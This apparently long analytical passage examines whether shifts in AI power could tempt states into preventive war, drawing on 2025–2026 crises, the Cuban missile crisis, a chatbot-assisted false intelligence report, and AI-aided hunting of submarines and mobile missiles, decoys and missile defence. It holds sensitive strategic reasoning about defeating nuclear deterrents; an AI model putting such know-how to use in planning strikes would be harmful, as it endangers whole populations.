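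On the night of 9 May, India hit at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. The base shares a large military compound with the headquarters for Pakistan's nuclear planning, though the two are more than a kilometre apart. Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time, with little visible effect. The next morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons, but about three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. A ceasefire followed that afternoon, by which time fewer than 200 people had died.

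Clary concludes that India remained "several doors away" from attacking Pakistan's nuclear forces. He adds that the available evidence cannot show whether Pakistan understood this.

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan. She argues that both governments took larger conventional risks because they believed they could keep the fighting below the nuclear threshold. But they often disagreed about who was escalating. Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attack, so India's response looked to many Pakistanis like fresh aggression. The two countries also drew opposite conclusions from the ceasefire. Prime Minister Modi said India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail", while Pakistan said its counterstrikes had shown that India had no room for conventional attacks.

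### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia, hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. Operators launched them near several airbases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

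Russia seemed to have warned against such an attack in the nuclear policy it published in November 2024, which allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical military sites if losing them would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Three days after the raid, President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond. Russia then attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles, all conventional. It had launched even more drones on the night before the raid, so it is hard to tell how much of the later attack was retaliation.

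Russia may have decided that its condition had not been met. Its missiles in silos and on submarines could still have destroyed any enemy, and Ukraine could not attack the rest of the arsenal. A nuclear strike would also have angered China and India, whose trade Russia needed. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders might have seen the raid as the start of a disarming first strike.

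### Where the nuclear threshold lies

These cases are evidence against a broad version of premise 3, in which any serious attack on a nuclear power risks a nuclear reply large enough to deter it. Nuclear-armed states have lost mountain posts, airbases and even bombers to attacks without replying with nuclear weapons. Their public warnings did not reliably predict their responses, partly because governments word such warnings vaguely to keep their choices open.

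The three episodes do not show that the risk was small. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 51 per cent chance of no nuclear use in any of them. That risk is several times the break-even risk for most of the declining states considered earlier. The cases also do not show how much more the victims would have tolerated.

None of these attacks aimed to halt a rival great power's rise. Pakistan wanted to weaken India's hold on Kashmir, India wanted to punish Pakistan, and Ukraine wanted to protect its cities from an invader. Each attack could succeed or fail without changing which side would be stronger in ten years. An attack that stopped a great power's rise would take away the long-term power it expected to gain, so its government would have more reason to risk nuclear war.

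A preventive attack would also make the fighting harder to end. India could say on 7 May that it was finished unless Pakistan hit back. A state attacking to prevent a rival's rise could not easily make that offer, because it would have to attack again if the rival rebuilt. Knowing this, the rival would have less reason to accept the first attack without retaliating. Repeated sabotage of a rival's AI projects would create the same problem.

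### Running a risk of war without choosing war

Instead of attacking, a declining state can start a crisis and raise the danger of war step by step, hoping that its rival will make concessions before the crisis gets out of control. This strategy, called brinkmanship, follows from Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance.

The earlier figures show why a declining state might find this attractive. Suppose waiting is worth 1 to it. A blockade has a 40 per cent chance of making the rival accept lasting terms worth 5, and a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear war worth −100. Otherwise the declining state backs down and gets 1. The blockade is then worth about 2.1, compared with 1 for waiting and −6 for an outright attack with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. Leaders could therefore be right to reject a preventive war but choose a blockade, as long as the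 blockade's risk of nuclear war stayed below about 1.6 per cent.

Powell shows that such crises depend on uncertainty about resolve, the highest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would accept to prevail. If both states knew which was more resolute, the less resolute one would give way at once, because escalating would only add risk before it lost. When neither is sure, each may escalate in the hope that the other will stop first. As the crisis goes on, each learns that its opponent is more resolute than it had thought, until one gives up or events get out of control.

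States in this model run much less risk than the most they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Holding out longer would improve its chance of winning, but not by enough to justify the added danger.

Decline can make these crises more likely. A state that expects to lose more by giving in will accept a higher risk, but its rival may not realise how much its resolve has grown. The rival may also assume that a weaker state will be more cautious. India and Pakistan have had a similar problem since their 2025 crisis, which each believes showed the other its limits.

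### Was the Cuban missile crisis about decline?

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers become dangerous when they expect a steep decline. They may start a war if they think nothing else can prevent the decline, or provoke a crisis if they think a tougher policy might be enough, knowing that the crisis could lead to a war they do not want. He applies this argument to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

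That October, an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Copeland argues that Kennedy accepted the danger because the missiles would shift the balance of power against the United States and he had to act before they were ready. Khrushchev's decision to send them fits the same pattern, since the United States was building long-range missiles much faster than the Soviet Union, and placing shorter-range ones in Cuba was a quick way to catch up.

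The transcripts of Kennedy's meetings give this reading only partial support. The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles would substantially change the strategic balance, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought they would not change it at all. Kennedy said it made little difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. He seemed more worried about standing by the public warning he had given in September against putting such missiles in Cuba, and he told his advisers that doing nothing after that would invite further challenges. Congressional elections were also three weeks away.

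Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, which was reasonable to fear after the Bay of Pigs. Copeland's argument is also open to a more general objection. The United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union in 1962 and would have stayed stronger with the missiles in place. If a temporary setback to a country with such a lead counts as decline, almost any crisis will seem to confirm the theory.

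Copeland could reply that lost prestige is a form of decline. That December, Kennedy said the missiles would have changed the balance of power politically, because "appearances contribute to reality." His remark makes it plausible that fear of decline was part of his reasoning, but it could also reflect concern for his reputation.

The crisis is better evidence for the kind of risk that Copeland and Schelling describe. Marc Trachtenberg, whose findings Powell quotes, concluded that leading American officials thought nuclear war could start without either side deciding on it, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to pressure Moscow. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Yet his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later wrote that a decision leading to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder".

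Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled his forces. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

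### A false report about a Chinese ship

Leaders can also risk war because they have been told something false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe such a case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

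The US military planned to intercept the ship, and armed personnel were preparing to board it while military aircraft were in the air, according to a CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report. An analyst at special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

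That may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

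A chatbot can make such mistakes more common by producing a convincing report faster than anyone checks it. The final check worked in this case, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials told CNN different parts of the American government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

The incident shows a gap in premise 5. Commanders who thought they were stopping a shipment of nuclear weapons parts might reasonably have accepted some risk of a clash with China. Weighing the costs carefully would not have protected them, because the benefit they expected did not exist.

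### Deterring a planned war and preventing every war

A 2008 RAND study that McClafferty uses distinguishes deliberate escalation from two unintended kinds. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but doesn't realise that its opponent will see the action as escalation. It is accidental when it results from an error, such as a technical failure or an attack on the wrong target. A threat of retaliation can discourage deliberate escalation, but it cannot stop a government from escalating unknowingly.

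Leaders choose preventive war deliberately, and they weigh the possible loss of their cities when they decide. Nuclear deterrence is therefore much better at preventing a planned preventive war than at keeping a crisis from escalating out of control.

A shift in power could still make nuclear war more likely without anyone planning one. Suppose a declining state provoked 20 crises over several decades, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war. The chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 10 per cent, even if the state's leaders never seriously considered a preventive attack.

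The record of the later Cold War may make this danger look smaller than it is. Richard Betts, in a passage Powell quotes, points out that confidence in deterrence rests largely on the years after 1962, when both superpowers had already learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba how far they could go. The limits between a declining state and a rising one may be less settled, because what each can demand of the other keeps changing.

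Governments can lower the risk of unintended escalation with more reliable equipment, longer decision times and better communication. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in May 2025, but on the last morning of the fighting India did not answer Pakistan's first call, at 9:15. The two countries used the same line to agree to a ceasefire at about 3:30 that afternoon, after American diplomats had spent hours passing messages between them.

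## Whether AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles

A government has less reason to rush in a crisis if it knows its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Under premise 6, a declining state can keep this security without matching its rival's technology. But submarines and missile trucks survive by hiding, and a rival that becomes much better at searching might find them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised this possibility early in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on superintelligence. He thought a country with superintelligence could become able to destroy its enemies' nuclear deterrents within years. In his scenario, better sensor networks would locate even the quietest submarines, and huge numbers of tiny drones would cross borders unnoticed to find and sabotage nuclear forces. He did not work through how such an attack would go.

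Nuclear specialists have voiced milder versions of the same worry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) warns that AI may erode some countries' ability to retaliate by helping an attacker find weapons that used to be hidden. The strategist James Johnson wrote in 2021 that AI could make hunting for mobile nuclear forces "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before" (quoted in Lin 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*).

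Predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, and Israel still needed days to hit Iran's mobile launchers.

### From a faint signal to a destroyed weapon

An attacker has to detect each hidden weapon, identify it, track it until the strike arrives, and hit it at almost the same moment as all the others.

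| Step | What AI could improve | What would stay difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picking faint signals out of noise | Signals too weak to reach any sensor |
| Identify | Telling submarines and launchers from other traffic | Decoys that look or sound the same |
| Keep track | Linking sightings and predicting movements | Gaps in coverage and random movement |
| Strike everything at once | Assigning weapons and correcting their aim | Flight times, broken hardware and lack of rehearsal |

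Errors build up from one step to the next. If each step worked 99 per cent of the time, about four out of 100 weapons would survive an attack. To keep the risk that any of the 100 survived below 3 per cent, an attacker could let each step fail only about once in 13,000 attempts.

### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies find submarines mainly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the ocean distorts it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines are getting quieter while commercial shipping makes the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines can be so hard to hear that they run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in February 2009.

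AI could help find submarines by picking faint sounds out of background noise and comparing them with other traces. A steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine leaves a wake that may show up faintly in satellite radar images. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?* (Modern War Institute, 2025), Iskander Rehman mentions another trace, tiny changes in water temperature. Each trace is weak evidence, but several in the same place at the same time would be much stronger.

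Software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. A submarine's magnetic disturbance fades with the cube of the distance, so detecting it at twice the distance requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Rehman's list also includes neutrinos from missile exhausts, which must be a mistake, because burning rocket fuel does not produce them. A submarine's reactor does produce neutrinos, but they pass through matter so easily that a useful detector would have to be enormous and very close.

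The ocean is also vast. If a submarine could be anywhere in 25 million square kilometres, roughly a quarter of the Atlantic, an attacker would need about eight million sensors that could each hear it from one kilometre away. At a range of ten kilometres, 80,000 would be enough, because the area a sensor covers grows with the square of its range. AI could probably help the attacker most by extending that range. But if each of those 80,000 sensors gave one false alarm a year, the attacker would have about 220 to check every day.

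Automated factories might make sensors cheap enough to buy in these numbers, but somebody would still have to put them in place and collect their data. Water muffles underwater drones' signals, and Winter-Levy points out that most of these drones have little endurance and can send covert messages only over short distances. Some sensors would also have to sit in waters the other side patrols, where its navy could remove them, jam them or play false sounds near them.

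An attacker that can follow submarines out of port does not have to search the whole ocean. Soviet submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, which helped the American navy track them during the Cold War. Large numbers of drones could wait at such chokepoints, and Rehman reports that Chinese analysts have discussed using them there against American submarines.

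Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines close to home, where ships, aircraft and underwater sensors can protect them. An enemy would have less water to search, but its drones would have to survive those defences. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays a suggestion from the researcher Andrew Lim that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy ships. But lakes offer less room to hide, and Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep.

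Winter-Levy also cites Tom Stefanick, who has studied how the two sides might respond to each other's improvements and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. This forecast is reasonable if navies have time to respond, but it would be less convincing if AI compressed 20 years of research into two or three.

### Watching for missile trucks

Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines. Satellites can photograph them, and China parades its own through Beijing, so an attacker has pictures to train an image-recognition program on. Winter-Levy considers this in many ways a proven use of AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software could sort through them much faster.

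Missile trucks are easy targets when parked at a known base, with or without AI, but are harder to find once they have scattered. Lalwani explains that crews hide them under nets and bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. Radar satellites can image the ground through darkness and cloud, but a satellite in low orbit circles the earth in about 90 minutes and is within range of any one place for only a few minutes. A crew that knows the satellites' orbits can move during the revisit time, which is the gap before the next satellite comes within range.

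The distance a truck can cover depends on the revisit time plus the time a weapon takes to arrive. If half an hour passes between the last sighting and the explosion, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen. If each warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, the attacker would need at least 70 warheads to cover that circle. If ten minutes pass, the attacker would need at least eight. A truck confined to roads has fewer places to go, so the real numbers would be lower.

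Winter-Levy mentions faster trucks as a cheap countermeasure. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could have reached in the same time. AI would help the attacker by predicting the truck's route from the roads, the terrain and the crew's past habits. Winter-Levy thinks this could cut the area an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

Continuous tracking would help an attacker even more, especially if it could correct a warhead's aim in flight. Most land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so without corrections, even a perfect map of every missile truck at launch would be out of date when the warheads landed.

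A commander could choose routes and hiding places by chance, and a program that had learned the crews' old patterns would then be little use for predicting their movements. Fearon observes that no computer can predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, because it lacks the necessary information. However, random movement does not hide a truck from a satellite overhead. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down or blind satellites to open gaps in coverage, though its enemy might take that as the start of a war.

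### Decoys

China has 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If it built nine convincing decoys for each, American planners would face 1,320 vehicles, nearly as many as the United States has warheads deployed on ballistic missiles.

AI could make such an attack much easier, but it still wouldn't be safe. If a program ruled out 95 per cent of the decoys and mistakenly ruled out 1 per cent of the real launchers, the United States would have to attack about 190 vehicles instead of 1,320. But there would be a 73 per cent chance that the program had ruled out at least one real launcher. A program set to rule out fewer vehicles would miss fewer launchers but leave more decoys to attack.

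Submarines can have decoys too. The simplest is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Rehman expects underwater drones to imitate missile submarines by changing their sound and other signatures as they move. He also thinks a defender could use AI to insert false images into a satellite feed. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have used large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar reflections of real equipment.

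Even before the recent advances in AI, experts disagreed about whether it could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a 2017 workshop where two groups discussed the question. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, decided that AI could track them. The other included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to produce fakes by trying to fool another. That group thought most machine learning was inherently vulnerable to deception, so states would be able to keep their launchers hidden.

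Lin also argues that the defender has an advantage because it knows its own weapons better than its enemy does and can test decoys against its own sensors before using them. This advantage would shrink if the defender's sensors and software were much worse than the enemy's, because a decoy that passed the defender's tests might not fool the enemy.

The defender also needs time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that deterrence survived earlier inventions partly because they arrived slowly. If the United States had possessed modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to use them. But the essay doubts that a strike on hidden forces alone would work, since decoys are cheap and the attacker would have to use its limited warheads on large areas of ocean. It expects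 China to use the time its arsenal provides to develop better protection with its own AI. Russia, which has very little AI capacity of its own, would be in a worse position.

### A plan that nobody can rehearse

Fearon's main objection applies even if the sensors work. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps by people, software and machines, and a great many of them would have to go right the first time. A plan with 5,000 essential steps, each 99.99 per cent reliable, would have only a 61 per cent chance of success.

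Good planners build in backups so that a single failure need not ruin an attack, and AI might be very good at designing those backups. Fearon's stronger point is that nobody could know how well the plan would work. Planners can simulate a nuclear attack, but the simulation depends on assumptions about the enemy that they cannot check. AI might improve the simulation without giving anyone a way to confirm the improvement.

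An attacker could still test the search itself in peacetime. If a system followed every Chinese missile truck for 500 days without a known failure, and each day was an independent test, its daily failure rate would very probably be below 0.6 per cent. A president might find that record persuasive.

The test would cover only known trucks, because the system could not record losing a truck it had never detected. Spies or later photographs might reveal some of the missed trucks, but the best-hidden weapons would be the least likely to appear in the record. The test would also measure only how well the system worked while China was behaving normally, and China could hide its best decoys and jammers until a crisis.

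### Whether the data are too hard to combine

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further than Fearon. He argues, based on theoretical computer science, that no computer, however powerful, can provide reliable knowledge of a whole battlefield. Lin's review explains that the information may be wrong and that combining it may take far too long.

The second reason is that many different situations could explain the same data. If satellites have spotted 100 vehicles, and each could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. More sensors would rule out many combinations, but they would also give the computer more evidence to reconcile.

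Nobody would check every combination in practice, so the difficulty depends on whether a fast method always exists. Bayesian inference, a standard way to combine uncertain evidence, calculates how probable each explanation is given the data. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* reports that researchers have proved the main problems in Bayesian inference "NP-hard or worse", including finding approximate answers. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

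An argument from NP-hardness therefore assumes that no such method exists, which computer scientists write as P ≠ NP. Nearly all of them believe this, but nobody has proved it. Fearon notes that Geist thinks the problem may be too hard even for quantum computers, a claim that would require another unproved assumption. Geist and his colleague Alvin Moon return to computational limits, along with limits from physics, in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025).

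In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

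The difference could be large. In one hour, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could solve a puzzle with up to 71 switches if n switches took 2ⁿ steps. If they took 2 to the power of √n steps, a slower-growing number chosen only for illustration, the computer could handle about 5,100 switches.

The refutation undercuts any claim that combining sensor data must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. The proofs that the problem is NP-hard still stand, and whether P equals NP is still an open question. A faster way to solve 3-SAT may also be little help with exact Bayesian inference, which requires adding up all the possible explanations rather than finding one solution that fits. Geist's argument survives if it needs only P ≠ NP, but it loses some of its force, because P ≠ NP implies only that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size,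 which can still be slower than exponential growth.

A more serious problem for Geist is that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that simplified versions of predicting how a protein folds are NP-hard. AI now predicts the shapes of most proteins well, and Fearon himself lists protein folding among its successes. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another online essay, concludes that complexity theory sets no practical limits on what AI can do.

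That goes a little too far for military problems. Unlike a protein, a missile force can deliberately create confusing situations, within the limits of its trucks, decoys and roads. Lin thinks a computer might still succeed if its designers understood the battlefield well enough to know that the worst cases would not arise, but an attacker would have to be very sure of that before starting a nuclear war.

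Lin also suggests settling for approximate answers, which often take much less computing. For some problems, a fast method can guarantee a result at least half as good as the best possible one. That might be good enough for an army destroying tanks, but in a disarming strike it could mean finding only half the launchers.

Geist's first reason, that the information may be wrong, is stronger because it does not depend on computing speed. If ten trucks look identical to every sensor and only one carries a missile, even the best possible program can only give each truck a one in ten chance of carrying it. This would be true even if P equalled NP. The attacker can look for a new difference between the trucks, such as their weight or engine heat, but the defender can then make the decoys match. Geist is therefore probably right that a disarming strike would remain very uncertain, but computer science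 does not guarantee it.

### A capability and the fear of one

A leader considering a disarming strike has to be almost certain it would work. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty, and asks whether the president would simply believe it. Most presidents would probably want to know the basis for that certainty.

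The laggard can become alarmed on much weaker evidence than the leader would need to attack. A leader would be foolish to attack with a system that had a 90 per cent chance of failing. But in the earlier illustration, a 10 per cent chance of disaster raised the break-even risk from 3 to 7.5 per cent, so the laggard might accept more than twice as much nuclear risk to stop the leader from finishing that system.

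Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising as long as others think it works. They add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a finished one. This could be because the rival still has time to act. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first".

Attacking would be a desperate response, because the laggard could usually make its forces harder to find at much lower risk. It could build more decoys, keep more submarines at sea or move its missile trucks more often. A government that feared losing its missiles might instead prepare to launch them on the first warning of an attack, which is more dangerous because a false alarm could then start a war. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as pressure to use the weapons or lose them.

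Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely even if AI improved its chances. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Rehman thinks uncertainty may drive states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but that it also gives them less reason to strike first, since they cannot be confident of success. He adds that any lead in finding weapons may be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

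The Soviet Union is a partial precedent for a country learning that its submarines can be tracked. From the late 1960s, John Walker, a spy in the American navy, passed the Soviets secrets that helped show how well the Americans could follow their submarines. The Soviets built quieter submarines and kept more of them near home, and they did not attack. But they also had more than a thousand missiles in silos. A country that was behind in AI and whose silos were already vulnerable would have less to rely on while it looked for a remedy.

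## Missile defence, command networks and AI-accelerated arms production

An attacker does not have to find every enemy weapon if it can shoot down the missiles that survive its first strike or block the order to launch them. A state with a long lead in AI might also build interceptors and other weapons faster than its rival could adapt.

### Stopping the survivors of a first strike

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles, according to CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*. Each is a rocket carrying a device that rams a warhead in space. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, puts each interceptor's chance of success at 55 per cent.

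In an attack with 300 warheads, 256 would get through even if all 44 of these interceptors hit their targets. But if an American first strike had destroyed 98 per cent of the 300, only six would be left, and the United States could fire seven interceptors at each. The chance of any warhead getting through would then be about 2 per cent, which is below the break-even risk of 3 per cent for a declining state that expected to lose everything in dispute.

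This calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys. In space, there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels just like a heavy warhead. If each of the six warheads came with nine convincing balloons, the United States would have 60 objects to hit and only 44 interceptors, and at least one warhead would almost certainly get through.

In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) doubt that even a small defence would work. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades, but no system has proved able to intercept a single warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They do not expect the present system to cope reliably with more than a few missiles carrying simple countermeasures in the next 15 years.

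Many warheads may also survive together. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. An attacker that destroyed everything except that submarine would still face more than twice as many warheads as it now has interceptors. Missile defence could therefore help much more against a few surviving missile trucks or silos than against a surviving submarine.

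Missile defence can also protect the victim's ability to retaliate. The Atlantic Council favours limited defences for American nuclear forces, leaders and command systems, partly because they would complicate a Russian or Chinese first strike. A country with 100 silos could secretly choose ten to defend. The attacker would not know which ten, so it would have to send extra warheads at all 100. Such a defence works if it saves a few silos, whereas a defence of cities has to stop almost every warhead.

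### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The plan has since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages. The first, due by 2028, would combine existing systems to stop a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a smaller "rogue" state. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed energy.

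Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. The CBO, Congress's budget office, estimates that a system doing roughly what Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures are probably for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its plans. The CBO also thinks Russia or China could overwhelm the $1.2 trillion system with their existing forces.

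Most of the cost in the CBO's estimate is for interceptors in orbit. A missile is easiest to stop while its engines are burning, because it is bright and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But this boost phase lasts only a few minutes, and satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are too far away to reach the missile in time. According to the estimate, quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the United States would need 7,800 interceptors to fire two at each of just ten missiles. Each interceptor would cost $22 million and last about five years.

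*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) explains why so many satellites are needed. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time left in the missile's burn after the defender detects the launch and decides to fire. If a missile burns for 190 seconds and the defender takes 30 seconds to react, an interceptor travelling at four kilometres a second can reach targets up to 640 kilometres away. The area it covers grows with the square of its reach, so halving the reach roughly quadruples the number of satellites needed.

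On these assumptions, Lair and colleagues estimate that the United States would need about 27,000 interceptors to have one within reach of every missile launched at the same time from a field of 110 Chinese silos. Starlink, the largest satellite network today, has about 10,500 satellites.

A first strike would greatly reduce the number of interceptors needed, because in the same model that number is proportional to the number of missiles. If only five missiles in the field survived, about 1,240 interceptors would be enough to have one in reach of each. China could respond with missiles that burn for only 100 seconds, which would cut the interceptors' reach to 280 kilometres and raise the number needed for five missiles to about 5,900. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Lair and colleagues cite, estimated in 1990 that such a missile would have to be only about 5 per cent heavier.

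None of this is close to ready. Twelve companies had passed ground tests of parts of their space interceptors by August 2026, and flight tests will start in 2027. The first large tests of Golden Dome as a whole focused on command systems and software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Trump has asked Congress for another $18 billion for the program through a special budget bill, but in September the Senate majority leader indicated the money was unlikely to come.

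### Ways around a missile shield

Lair and colleagues write that Russia or China could also defeat interceptors in orbit by launching cheap unarmed missiles to use them up, dazzling their sensors with lasers, or shooting them down. A 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory found that small anti-satellite missiles would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. The ones Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed. American officials say that Russia is working on an orbital nuclear weapon, which could disable large numbers of satellites at once.

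Some of these methods would be hard to use after a surprise attack. Anti-satellite missiles and lasers would have to survive the first strike, and commanders would have to coordinate them with the remaining nuclear forces. Faster engines and decoys are more dependable because they are part of any missile that survives.

A state can also send its missiles along a route that the opponent's defences do not cover. Putin has suggested that Russia's new Sarmat missile could fly over the South Pole and avoid American radars and interceptors, most of which guard against attacks from the north. A related method, fractional orbital bombardment, puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. Interceptors in space could still attack either weapon just after launch, while its engines are burning.

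Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would avoid missile defences altogether and could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how close it is to deployment, or even whether it exists. Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, see two Russian weapons demonstrations in autumn 2025 as a preview of what a very ambitious shield would encourage. But Golden Dome cannot have started this competition, because Putin was already talking about Poseidon in 2018.

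A state could even hide nuclear weapons in its rival's territory before a war, much as the Soviet Union might have smuggled bombs into American harbours in 1950. No missile shield could stop them. But these weapons would be far from their owner's guards and might be stolen. Their owner could also detonate them without warning, which would make them as useful for a first strike as for retaliation. A government that discovered one in its capital would probably not believe its rival had put it there only to retaliate. Nuclear weapons kept in orbit would cause similar alarm, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans them.

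### Attacking the command system

Pimpale sets out the steps a country has to complete to launch its silo missiles before an attack lands. Its sensors have to detect and report the attack, its leaders have to decide what to do, their orders and codes have to reach the crews, and the missiles have to get clear of their silos. An attacker could protect itself from those missiles by delaying any one of these steps long enough.

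How long an attacker would need to block launch orders depends on the weapon. Intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast could take ten minutes or less. If silo crews were cut off for an hour, their missiles could therefore be destroyed before they received orders to launch. An hour's delay would matter much less to a submarine, which can stay hidden and wait for orders. To stop it from retaliating, the attacker would have to block its orders for weeks or months, or find and sink it.

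A cyberattack on London's computers would not change the instructions Britain has prepared in case an attack destroys its leadership. Each prime minister writes them in a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, to be opened only if that happens.

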